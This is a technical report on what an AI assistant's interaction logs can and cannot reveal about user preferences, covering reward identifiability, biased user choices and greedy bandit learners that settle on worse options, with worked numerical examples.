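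One more comparison is enough to predict how A would fare against D, even though nobody has compared those two. If people also compare B with C and split evenly, then B and C have the same utility, and A must beat D about 95% of the time. This inference depends on the model's assumption that all options lie on one scale. Fang and colleagues note that the assumption fails for preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

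An assistant can easily produce unlinked groups. Suppose A and B are long answers to a question about a job offer, and C and D are brief ones. If the assistant always answers such questions at length, and a developer draws both candidates for each side-by-side test from it, the tests will only compare long answers with other long answers. If the developer then tests a brief version of the assistant in the same way, the log will contain both styles but no evidence about which is better. To get that evidence, some tests have to compare a long answer with a brief one.

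Theoretical guarantees for preference training have the same limit. Kang proves that comparisons between a reference model's answers identify the reward, up to a constant for each context, on the model's support (the answers it could produce), provided the true reward is among those the learner considers. Training under the usual KL penalty then shifts probability among those same answers. Kang also shows that the total loss from picking the wrong top answer stays bounded, but this loss is measured against the best answer in the support, which excludes any better answer the reference model would never write.

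### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general theory of such gaps. Let f be the function that turns a reward function R into the data it would generate with unlimited samples. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and this relation sorts all possible reward functions into groups. Let g be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient for that purpose if

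f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The two sets of utilities for A to D belong to the same group. A is better than B in both sets, so the data suffice for choosing between those two, but the best of the four options differs between the sets. The table at the start of this section applies the same test, with the assistant's log as f and each question in turn as g.

Skalse and colleagues work out, for many kinds of data about multi-step behaviour, which rewards the data cannot distinguish. If people compare complete interactions, and their chance of a mistake follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward remains ambiguous in two ways. Credit can move between steps, for instance from a helpful answer to the clarifying question before it, without changing any comparison. The reward can also take any value on steps that can never occur, which Skalse and colleagues call a mask.

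Noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones. If people always chose the better answer, A would beat B 100% of the time whether it was slightly better or far better. Because people make more mistakes when two answers are close, a 73% win rate for A reveals the size of the gap. But this depends on an assumed formula for how mistakes vary with the gap, which real people's mistakes may not follow.

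These results are a best case for an assistant's developer, because the idealized data include every interaction possible in the environment. A real log has a larger mask, which covers everything the assistant never does. Another result concerns an agent that already acts optimally. Its behaviour leaves the reward almost unconstrained in situations it never visits, but an observer can at least conclude that the actions it takes are the best ones. Similarly, a person who always picks a favourite reveals what it is. In an assistant's log, however, the assistant makes the choices, so they reveal only its own estimates of what the user prefers.

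Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone if each resolves something the other leaves open. For example, comparisons measure differences between answers but leave the overall level arbitrary, and satisfaction ratings measure that level. But if neither source includes brief answers to personal questions, combining the sources won't show how much users value such answers.

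### One person's departures from the average

A developer who wants to personalize an assistant needs to know how each user differs from the rest. We can add two terms to the earlier model, pᵢ for how generously user i judges answers in general and dᵢ(a) for that user's taste for answer a. Someone who only asks about personal decisions sees only long answers, so the log determines the sum pᵢ + dᵢ(long) but not either term separately. If that user is rarely satisfied, we can't tell from the log whether they judge all answers harshly or dislike long ones.

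Varied answers make it possible in principle to separate the two parts, but estimating them for one person takes a lot of data. PRISM participants saw several answers to each prompt, and Chen and colleagues found that participants differed consistently in how much they valued length. The average weight on length was 0.23 in standardized units, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives length a negative weight. Those people are hard to identify because the median participant had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights for all the features separately from two random halves of the conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. The baseline accuracy for predicting which answer a person would rate higher was 65.8%. The best use of personal information raised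 it by 0.13 percentage points, and a better model of the average person raised it by 1.11 points.

Pooling comparisons from many people also hides how much people differ. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward r and a spread s, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both. For example, doubling every average and every spread would not change how often people prefer one answer to another. The paper proposes also collecting two absolute judgments of each answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The shares of people who say yes to each give two equations for the two unknowns, but only for answers in the data.

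### What users volunteer

Users sometimes provide evidence about responses the assistant did not give. When someone writes "make it shorter", the log shows that they expect to prefer a shorter answer, which the assistant's own choices could not have revealed. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to a user's past conversations, relies on this idea. It assumes that users' interventions are, on average, attempts to get a more satisfying response, but allows that some follow-ups merely continue the task.

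If a user asks for a shorter answer and the assistant complies, the log also records the user's reaction to a brief answer. This reaction doesn't fill the empty cell in the table of satisfaction rates, because people who ask for brevity are unusual. If a tenth of advice-seekers ask for a shorter answer and 90% of them like the result, the other nine tenths might still like brief answers much less.

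The context has changed too, since a person who asks for a summary has already read the long version. Liu, Zhang and Choi, whose labelled chats appeared earlier, found some evidence that this matters. They used a reward model, a program trained to predict people's ratings, to compare chatbots' replies before and after a complaint. The later reply scored higher 58% of the time when the program's input included the complaint, but only 25% when it didn't. Many of the later replies apparently made sense only as corrections.

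The absence of a request is even harder to interpret. The share of users who ask for an alternative is a product of three things:

share who would prefer it × share of those who know it exists × share of those who bother to ask.

Suppose 30% of advice-seekers would prefer a brief answer, and another 30% would prefer the assistant to ask about their circumstances first. Everyone knows that an answer can be shorter, but only one in ten realizes that the assistant could begin with questions. If a third of the people who want a change and know it is possible ask for it, 10% of advice-seekers will request brevity and 1% will request questions. A developer who ranked improvements by the number of requests would put brevity far ahead, although the two are equally popular. Requests therefore overrepresent experienced users and familiar alternatives. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that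 help people choose products and other options, builds in this mechanism. Its simulated users reveal some preferences only after the assistant mentions the specific option concerned, not just its general category. This is a plausible assumption about people, not a finding.

People's requests are informative when they know the alternatives. Chen and colleagues searched the comments that PRISM participants wrote after each conversation and found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the requests came from earlier conversations. But these participants had usually just seen several answers of different lengths, which an ordinary user has not. Requests also depend on what people have been shown. The median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, which probably explains much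 of the demand for longer ones. The search rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader would have found, missing indirect ones such as a wish for more examples.

### When people misjudge what they received

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a person's reaction to an answer often doesn't reflect what the person wants, as this report has assumed so far. People give opinions on matters they have never thought about, and they construct preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A user who has never seen a brief answer to a personal question may have no settled view of one, and would form a reaction only on seeing it.

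A steady bias can be even harder to detect than inconsistency. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among K options. Option k succeeds with probability μₖ, which the user doesn't know. The user learns by Thompson sampling, keeping a range of plausible success rates for each option. For each choice, the user draws one rate at random from each range, picks the option with the highest draw and updates that option's range after the outcome. An observer, such as an AI system, sees which options the user chooses but not the outcomes.

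The user may misperceive the outcomes. In the simplest case, which Biechy and colleagues call a static bias, the user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. Option k then seems to succeed with probability

νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ).

Their Theorem 4.3 shows that, over any number of rounds, this user's choices have exactly the same distribution as those of an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose options actually succeed with probabilities νₖ. For example, with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, a biased user whose options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time acts just like an unbiased user whose options succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time.

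The proof goes round by round. Both users begin with the same beliefs, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. Whichever option k they choose, each perceives a success with probability νₖ. Their updated beliefs therefore have the same distribution, and the argument repeats for the next round. No method can use their choices to tell the two users apart better than guessing, because its error rates for the two users always add up to 1.

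Biechy and colleagues gave such choice histories to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and asked it to classify the users. Its accuracy was between 0.488 and 0.507 for histories of 25 to 400 choices, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Statistical classifiers did no better on histories of up to 800 choices. The theorem guarantees this result for any classifier, so the tests are evidence that the simulation works but provide little evidence about Qwen3-4B in particular.

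How much the ambiguity matters again depends on the question being asked. An observer who only wants to know which option is best can ignore the bias if u is larger than v, because the options keep their order. If v is larger, the order reverses. A user with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, like one of those simulated, comes to favour the option that fails most often.

#### An intervention that can separate them

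Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which misperception depends on what the user already believes. This user recognizes every success but increasingly mistakes failures for successes as confidence in an option grows. In a simulation with four options, users initially favoured one that succeeded half the time. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 got stuck on it, although another option succeeded 80% of the time. It is an open question whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone.

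An observer who can intervene can test for confirmation bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user notices and switches, while a biased user perceives most of the failures as successes and carries on. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is already confident enough in the option, a finite run of failures can distinguish the two kinds of user with any accuracy up to a limit set by the strength of the bias. In their simulations, 16 rounds gave 95% accuracy when the observer could also force the user to keep choosing the option. When the observer could only make the option fail after the user freely chose it, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 failures on average instead of 16.

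The test can fail to detect a static bias. If v = 0, the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. The biased and unbiased users then both see a forced failure as a failure, so their beliefs change in the same way and their choices remain indistinguishable however often the observer intervenes. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate by how much.

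They did not test any of this on people, and they consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for a real product. They say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and they propose low-stakes tests with users' consent and evidence that users can check.

#### Why more variety would not be enough

This problem differs from the one in the assistant's log. Biechy and colleagues' user can try every option, so the observer may see plenty of varied behaviour, but it doesn't see what actually happened after each choice. In their simulations, an observer who could see the true outcomes soon learned which kind of user it was observing. Seeing the user's own impressions would not have helped, because the proof shows that these also have the same distribution for both users.

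The same arithmetic applies to satisfaction ratings. Suppose the assistant filled the empty cell by choosing the length of its answers to personal questions at random, and 80% of people were satisfied with long answers and 70% with brief ones. If people are satisfied with all good advice and no bad advice, then long answers gave good advice 80% of the time and brief ones 70%. But if people are also satisfied with half of the bad advice they receive, then long answers gave good advice only 60% of the time and brief ones 40%. More random variation would make the satisfaction rates more precise, but the developer would need a separate measure of whether the advice was good to distinguish these two cases.

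## When a system that never experiments settles on a worse option for good

The assistants in the previous sections followed a fixed policy. Many real systems update their estimates as reactions arrive, so they could in principle correct an early mistake, but only if they keep collecting the relevant data. A greedy learner always picks the option with the best current estimate. It never explores, meaning it never deliberately picks another option to learn more about it.

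Suppose an assistant gets only one kind of request and can answer in two styles. Style A satisfies 60% of users and style B satisfies 70%. The developer tries each style on one user. From then on, the assistant uses the style with the higher share of satisfied users so far, and it breaks ties at random.

| Trial of A | Trial of B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Not satisfied | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | A for good |
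| Not satisfied | Satisfied | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | B for good |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | Either may win |
| Not satisfied | Not satisfied | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | The first style to satisfy someone wins for good |

In the top row, B's estimate is 0%. A's estimate may fall, but never to 0%, because it always includes the first satisfied user, so the assistant never uses B again. In the bottom row, the assistant settles on A slightly less than half the time. The total probability of settling on A, the worse style, is therefore at least 23%.

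Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. An assistant stuck on A satisfies ten fewer users in every hundred than it would with B. After a million users, that adds up to 100,000, and the log has enough data to estimate A very accurately but only one row about B. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, regret grows in proportion to the number of users, which is called linear regret. With a good exploring algorithm, it would grow only with the logarithm of that number.

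### Sellers who stop learning

The general form of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines whose payouts the player doesn't know. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit Robbins (1952) with noticing that a greedy player can get stuck on a worse machine. Robbins proposed scheduling some experiments in advance.

Economists then found that even a player who experiments optimally may stop too soon. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and values future profit less than present profit. An experiment costs money now and pays off later, so after enough disappointing results the seller may rationally give up on the best price. This outcome became known as incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000) generalized the result in *Incomplete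 Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*. A player who values present and future rewards equally but has a limited number of rounds must also balance learning against earning. Jacko (2019) explains in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that the number of rounds then determines how much weight learning gets, as the discount on future profit does for Rothschild's seller.

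A greedy learner can fail even when it is patient and has a wide choice of options. Keskin and Zeevi recount the case of a controller that sets an input, observes the output, refits its model by least squares and sets the next input as if the fitted model were exact. Simulations by Anderson and Taylor in 1976 suggested that the estimates would converge to the truth. Lai and Robbins disproved this in 1982 with an example in which the input can drift to the edge of its permitted range and stay there. In 2014, den Boer and Zwart proved a similar result for a seller adjusting a price. Keskin and Zeevi showed that the input can also settle inside the range, at a value where the outcomes carry no information about the unknown quantity.

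*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price p, the probability of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p under curve 0 and 0.8 − 0.3p under curve 1.

| Price | Chance of a sale, curve 0 | Chance of a sale, curve 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (best under curve 0) | 70% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
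| 1.33 (best under curve 1) | 20% | 40% |

After every customer, the seller updates q, its probability that curve 1 is correct, and then charges the price that maximizes expected profit from the next customer. When q is two thirds, that price is exactly 1. Both curves predict the same chance of a sale at this price, so the next customer's decision leaves q unchanged, and the seller charges 1 forever.

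The belief doesn't have to start at two thirds for this to happen. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines, q can approach this value but never jump past it. A seller who starts at q = 0.5 therefore never becomes sure of curve 1, even if it is correct. If curve 0 is correct, the probability of getting stuck is

q₀(1 − q̂) / [q̂(1 − q₀)] = (0.5 × 1/3) / (2/3 × 0.5) = 1/2,

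where q₀ is the starting belief and q̂ is two thirds. Averaged over the two curves, the seller stops learning three times out of four, at a price that is best under neither curve. It yields 6% less profit than the best price under curve 1 and 8% less under curve 0.

Small changes to the problem can prevent this. With two S-shaped demand curves, Harrison and colleagues found that the seller's preferred price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief passed 54%. The jump skipped the uninformative price, 0.95, and the seller quickly learned which curve was true. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a learner can also avoid incomplete learning by basing its estimates on a suitably chosen window of recent data. In both papers, nearly every price or input is informative about the same unknown quantity, whereas users' reactions to an assistant's style A may provide no information about how they would react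 to style B.

### How likely failure is

The results on pricing and control showed that the probability of failure is above zero, but mostly did not show how large it is. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) addresses that question for two options, where trying one gives no information about the other. Its motivating example is a website where each customer reads all the earlier reviews and then buys whichever product looks better. Together, the customers behave like a greedy learner.

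Suppose the developer tries each style on ten users instead of one. B's estimate is 0% only if all ten are dissatisfied, which has a probability of six in a million, but the assistant can abandon B after a much less extreme result. There is a 15% chance that B satisfies five or fewer of its ten users, and a 47% chance that A's share of satisfied users stays above one half from the tenth trial on. The two events are independent, so the probability that both happen and the assistant never uses B again is at least 7%.

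Banihashem and colleagues prove the general version. With N₀ starting trials of each option and a difference of Δ between their success rates, the probability that nobody ever picks the better option again is at least of order

(1/√N₀) × e^(−O(N₀Δ²)),

where O(·) hides a constant factor. The proof has the same two ingredients as the calculation above: the better option's starting average is unusually low, and the worse option's average never falls far below its true value. For a difference of ten points, 1/Δ² is 100. Up to roughly that many starting trials, the exponential factor matters little, and a developer would need four times as many trials to halve the bound. Beyond that, it falls quickly.

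A cautious system can also settle on a worse option for good. Such a system could rank options by a pessimistic score, such as the average minus a margin √(η/n), where n is the number of trials and η sets the degree of caution. The margin shrinks only for options the system uses, so an option it stops using keeps its penalty. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with enough starting data relative to η, pessimistic learners have the same lower bound on failure as greedy ones, even if their caution varies from user to user.

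An optimistic learner, which adds the margin instead of subtracting it, favors options with few trials. It does better, but if η is fixed it can still fail, with probability at least e^(−O(η)). The same lower bound covers any rule that gives each option a score within its margin of the average, including rules that pick the score at random. UCB1, a standard exploring algorithm, avoids the problem by letting η grow with the logarithm of the number of users. Even if only a small share of customers overrate products with few reviews, their purchases produce the data that stops the others from choosing the worse product too often.

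### Decoys

So far, A has revealed nothing about B, but in practice a developer may know something that connects them. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determine exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy learner from settling on a worse option for good. Their basic case has a single context, but their results also cover problems in which the context varies.

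A learner chooses among K options. A reward function f gives each option a its average reward f(a), between 0 and 1. The learner is given a finite set F of candidate functions, one of which is the true function f\*, and each candidate has a single best option. The learner starts with T₀ trials. In each round after that, it finds the candidate with the smallest sum of squared errors on all the data so far and takes that candidate's best option.

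A candidate f_dec is a decoy if its best option, a_dec, is not truly the best, but f_dec gives the correct reward for it:

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*),

where a\* is the truly best option. In the example, the truth is that A satisfies 60% and B 70%. A candidate in which A satisfies 60% and B only 50% is a decoy. Someone who believes it will use A, and will find that A satisfies 60% of users, exactly as predicted.

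A problem is self-identifiable if it has no decoy, which means that for every inferior option, knowing its true average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. Knowing this need not show which option is best or by how much. The condition resembles the test by Skalse and colleagues in the previous section. Here the data are the reactions to a single option, and the question is whether that option could be the best.

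Suppose the only candidates are the truth and this decoy. If B's one starting trial fails, the squared error for that trial is 0.7² = 0.49 under the truth and 0.5² = 0.25 under the decoy, so the learner adopts the decoy and uses A. Both candidates make the same prediction about A, so further reactions to A can't change which candidate fits better. The starting trial fails with probability 30%, and a failure after a successful first trial would add to the chance of getting stuck on A.

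Now suppose the developer knows that the two rates add up to 130%, perhaps because everyone likes at least one of the styles and a known share of people like both. If A satisfies 60%, then B must satisfy 70%, which rules out the decoy. If the first trials are as unlucky as before, with a success for A and a failure for B, the learner starts with A. After 20 trials of A with 12 successes, the best fit in whole percentages is 63% for A and 67% for B, so the learner switches to B because of results from users who saw only A.

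The developer doesn't need an exact formula for this. Knowing that B satisfies at least 65% of users would also exclude every decoy in which A satisfies 60%.

### Both halves of the theorem

Theorem 3 of Slivkins and colleagues formalizes this using Γ(f), the smallest nonzero difference between f and any other candidate on any option. If Γ(f) is small, the learner needs a lot of data to tell the candidates apart.

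- Success: if the problem is self-identifiable, then for any starting data the expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f\*))² × O(log t).
- Failure: if there is a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each option, then with some probability p_dec > 0 it takes the decoy option in every later round. This probability is at least e^(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)).

In the second case, the expected regret is at least

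(t − T₀) × p_dec × [f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec)],

which is linear in t.

To prove the first half, suppose the learner has taken an inferior option a many times, on the order of K log t / Γ(f\*)². With high probability, a's observed average is then within Γ(f\*)/2 of its true value. The true function's total error over the whole log is at most K × O(log t) beyond the noise that every candidate shares. Any candidate that is wrong about a is wrong by at least Γ(f\*), so it misses the observed average by at least Γ(f\*)/2. Over that many trials, this makes its total error larger than the true function's. The best-fitting candidate must therefore be right about a. But in a self-identifiable problem, any candidate that is right about a also ranks some other option above it, so the learner won't choose a again. Adding up the trials over at most K inferior options gives the bound.

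The second half needs two unlucky events. First, the single starting trial of every option other than a_dec gives a result within Γ(f_dec)/2 of the decoy's prediction. Second, the running average for a_dec stays within Γ(f_dec)/2 of its true value in every later round. If both happen, no candidate fits any option better than the decoy does. The learner therefore takes a_dec, gets no new data on the other options, and takes a_dec again in every later round. The two events depend on different trials, so they are independent, and each has a probability above zero.

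### Success that takes no skill

The argument for success depends little on the learner being greedy. Slivkins and colleagues call an algorithm information-aware if it never takes an option once it has determined the option's average reward with high confidence and that reward shows the option is inferior. Taking such an option would neither earn the best reward nor provide new information. They prove that in a self-identifiable problem, every information-aware algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

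In the example with the known total, this includes an algorithm that keeps using A as long as A could be the best. After enough trials, A's results rule that out, and the algorithm has to switch. So if a greedy assistant found the better style here, that would not show that greedy choice is a good way to learn.

A greedy learner can fail even when the problem is easy. If the truth and the decoy are the only candidates, a hundred trials of B would be enough to distinguish 70% from 50% with an error rate of about 2%. Slivkins and colleagues compare self-identifiability with the Graves–Lai coefficient, a standard measure of how much reward an optimal algorithm must give up to check its conclusion. The greedy learner fails in one of their examples where the coefficient is zero, meaning that checking sacrifices almost no reward, and succeeds in another where the coefficient is above zero.

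### How common decoys are

Knowing that two rates add up to 130% is unusually convenient. Slivkins and colleagues also examine the kinds of knowledge that bandit researchers usually assume, rounding rewards and parameters to a grid so that the set of candidates is finite. They find that almost every problem of each kind has decoys.

In a linear bandit, an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose an answer is long (+1) or brief (−1) and cheerful (+1) or plain (−1), with true weights of 0.5 for length and 0.2 for cheerfulness. The best answer is long and cheerful.

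| Answer | Score with true weights (0.5, 0.2) | Score with decoy weights (0.2, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Long, cheerful | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Long, plain | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Brief, cheerful | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Brief, plain | −0.7 | −0.1 |

An assistant that acts on the decoy weights gives long, plain answers and gets the score of 0.3 that those weights predict. The general construction also flips the least important feature of the best option, then chooses new weights that make the flipped option the best without changing its score. This works for two or more features if the options include every combination of extremes, except when the flipped option's score would be negative or too close to zero.

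In a Lipschitz bandit, the rewards of two options can differ by at most a known multiple of the distance between them. For example, a developer might know that adding one sentence to an answer never changes satisfaction by more than two points. Any inferior option with a reward above zero can then be a decoy option. The decoy function gives that option its correct reward and makes the rewards of all other options fall with distance from it as steeply as the limit allows, down to zero.

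Polynomial bandits add the assumptions that the options are numbers, such as answer lengths, and that the average reward follows a polynomial. Suppose satisfaction follows a parabola that peaks at 80% for answers of 300 words and is 75% at 250 words. Moving the parabola so that it peaks at 75% for answers of 250 words produces a decoy. The learner could know the exact shape of the curve and still settle on answers that are 50 words too short. Slivkins and colleagues prove this for nearly all parabolas on their grid, and for higher-degree polynomials under further conditions on where the peak lies.

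*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that bandits with a finite number of options typically have a positive probability of failure. Results are more mixed when contexts vary, because differences among users and requests can sometimes substitute for experiments.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The failure probability is positive but may be tiny. Suppose the candidates for A and B are all pairs of whole percentages with a single best style. Then Γ is 0.01 and K/Γ² is 20,000. If the hidden constant were 1, the guaranteed minimum would be e^(−20,000), which has more than 8,000 zeros after the decimal point. Linear regret with a slope that small would not matter in practice. The true probability can be far higher, as in the first example, where it is 18%, but Slivkins and colleagues say that finding good constants for arbitrary sets of candidates appears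 difficult. They obtain better constants in a separate theorem that also allows infinitely many candidates, but that theorem leaves some borderline problems undecided.

The success guarantee can be just as weak in practice. If the total is known to be 130% and the candidates are whole percentages, (K/Γ)² is 40,000. Multiplying this by the natural logarithm of a million, about 14, gives a bound of roughly 550,000 lost users after a million users, again if the constant is 1. Using the worse style for everyone would lose only 100,000, so the bound becomes informative only after many more users. In the worked example, however, the learner switched after 20 users.

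The theorem also concerns only a greedy learner that acts on the single best-fitting candidate, whereas the seller in the pricing example averages over two. With those two demand curves and a finite list of prices, neither curve is a decoy for the other, because the two curves predict different profits at each curve's best price. A seller who acted on the better-fitting curve would charge either 0.78 or 1.33 and would eventually learn which curve is right. The seller who averages ends up charging the one price at which sales can't show which curve is right.

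The failure half doesn't strictly cover thumbs-up ratings, which are either 0 or 1. Slivkins and colleagues prove it for rewards with bell-shaped noise and extend it to rewards spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. The direct calculations for A and B, and the results of Banihashem and colleagues, cover thumbs-up ratings when the options are unrelated.

A more practical limitation is that the truth must be among the candidates. Suppose the developer wrongly believes that the two rates add up to 110%. An assistant that has settled on A observes 60% satisfaction, infers that B would satisfy 50% and stays with A. The false assumption rules out the true rates but not the decoy, in which A satisfies 60% and B satisfies 50%, and users' reactions to A can't reveal the error.

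Finally, the failure result assumes one starting trial per option, but developers usually test more than that. If they tried each style on 1,000 randomly chosen users before switching to greedy choice, B would beat A in all but about one in a million such tests, and the assistant would almost certainly settle on B. But this test is itself an experiment, and it protects only the styles the developer included. A style whose advantage is one point instead of ten would still finish behind in almost a third of such tests.

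## When variety among users and requests replaces experiments

A greedy learner gets stuck when the option it estimates to be best provides no information about the others. Differences among users can prevent this, because a learner that chooses different options for different users keeps collecting data on all those options without experimenting. A formula that links reactions to contexts then lets it apply what it learns from one group to another.

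Suppose fact-seekers write requests of one to three sentences and advice-seekers write five to seven, with all six lengths equally common. Brief answers satisfy 90% of users minus five percentage points for each sentence in the request, and long answers satisfy 50% plus five points for each sentence. The assistant is told that both relationships are linear, but not what the figures are. It gives each user the answer length with the higher predicted satisfaction rate.

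| Sentences in the request | Brief answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | (55%) |
| 2 | 80% | (60%) |
| 3 | 75% | (65%) |
| 5 | (65%) | 75% |
| 6 | (60%) | 80% |
| 7 | (55%) | 85% |

The figures in brackets come from extending the two fitted lines, not from reactions in the log. Satisfaction still averages 80% in each group, as in the running example, but the two empty cells now have an estimate of 60%.

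This works only because requests vary within each group. If every fact-seeker wrote two sentences, the log would contain only one point on the line for brief answers, and a line of any slope can pass through one point.

The same variation lets a greedy learner correct some of its mistakes. Suppose unlucky early reactions lead the assistant to rate brief answers 15 points too low. It then predicts that brief answers will satisfy 60% of people who write three sentences, against 65% for long answers, and wrongly gives these people long ones. But people who write one or two sentences still get brief answers, which satisfy 85% and 80% of them, respectively. As their reactions accumulate, the fitted line rises until the three-sentence users get brief answers again. If the initial error were more than 30 points, however, the assistant would predict that long answers are better for everyone. It would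 never give another brief answer, so it would never get the data to correct the error.

### Covariate diversity

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a condition that rules out such lasting errors. They describe each context by a vector X of recorded features, or covariates. Each option i has a weight vector βᵢ, and its average reward is the weighted sum X·βᵢ. The greedy learner estimates each option's weights by least squares from the users who received that option. With two options, it picks the first whenever X·u is positive, where u is the first option's estimated weight vector minus the second's.

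Covariate diversity holds if there is a number λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u and every vector v of length 1,

E[(X·v)² × 1{X·u ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, however wrong the current estimates are, the users who would get each option are numerous and varied enough to reveal all of its weights.

For example, suppose there are two independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Every kind of user then has an equally common opposite. If X·u is positive for one, it is negative for the other, so the same estimates lead them to different options. Here λ₀ is one half. The condition also holds for many continuous distributions centred on zero, such as truncated bell curves.

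With two options and covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove that a greedy learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, and no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general. The first step of the proof is short. If no context vector is longer than x_max, then (X·v)² is at most x_max², so the condition implies

P(X·u ≥ 0) ≥ λ₀ / x_max².

Each option therefore has at least this probability in every round. In the example with two features, the bound is one quarter, and the true probability is at least one half. The data on each option also vary in every direction, so the estimated weights converge to the true ones. The theorem also assumes that few users are almost indifferent between the options. Without that assumption, regret may grow with the square root of the number of users. A version of the result covers yes-or-no reactions that follow a logistic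 curve.

The condition is demanding because it rules out an intercept, a term that shifts an option's value by the same amount for everyone. An intercept is equivalent to a feature that equals 1 for every user. If u is −1 on that feature and 0 on the rest, X·u is −1 for everyone, so nobody gets the first option and the average in the condition is zero. The lines in the sentence example have intercepts of 90% and 50%, which is why a large enough error could last. The condition also excludes the previous section's case, in which one style satisfies 70% of users and the other 60%, regardless of who is asking.

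### Starting greedy and checking the data

A developer may not know whether covariate diversity holds. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that experiments only if its data turn out to be too uniform:

1. For the first t₀ rounds, choose greedily.
2. After each later round t, take the users who have received a given option and add up (X·v)² over them, using the direction v that makes the total smallest. Do this for every option.
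3. If any option's total is below λ₀t/4, switch permanently to an algorithm that schedules experiments. Otherwise, continue greedily.

If λ₀ is unknown, the developer can estimate it from the first t₀ rounds. The check depends on who received each option, not on how users reacted. In the sentence example, an assistant that stopped giving brief answers would soon fail the check, because the total for brief answers would stay fixed while the threshold kept rising.

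Greedy-First has logarithmic regret even without covariate diversity and with more than two options, under assumptions that are standard for exploring algorithms. If there are two options and covariate diversity holds, it most likely never experiments. But it always switches to experimenting if some option is worse for everyone, since any good algorithm gives such an option to an ever smaller share of users. The developer can then decide whether to test the option properly or drop it.

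Bastani and colleagues ran simulations with two options and three features over 10,000 rounds. With covariate diversity, the greedy learner had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First never switched in 1,000 runs. When they added an intercept, the greedy learner's average regret grew linearly. Greedy-First switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one version and 139 in another, and it had the lowest average regret in both. Greedy choice apparently worked in most runs, but its regret in the others was large enough to dominate the average.

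### When small variations are enough

Covariate diversity requires each option to be the better one for a sizeable share of users. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, call this restrictive and show that much smaller variations can be enough if all options have the same weights.

The assistant in the previous section gave only long, plain answers because it acted on weights of 0.2 for length and −0.1 for cheerfulness instead of the true 0.5 and 0.2. Now suppose some requests allow slightly warmer answers, so that the cheerfulness of its plain answers is −1 half the time and −0.9 otherwise.

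| Cheerfulness of a long, plain answer | Score with true weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.9 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The reactions now reveal the mistake, because the two average scores give the equations w₁ − w₂ = 0.30 and w₁ − 0.9w₂ = 0.32, whose only solution is the true weights. The assistant can therefore learn that people like cheerful answers without ever having given one.

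The assistant would learn this slowly. If individual reactions have a standard deviation of 1, it needs about 9,000 reactions to each kind of answer before the discrepancy is twice its standard error. If the tone varied a tenth as much, it would need 100 times as many.

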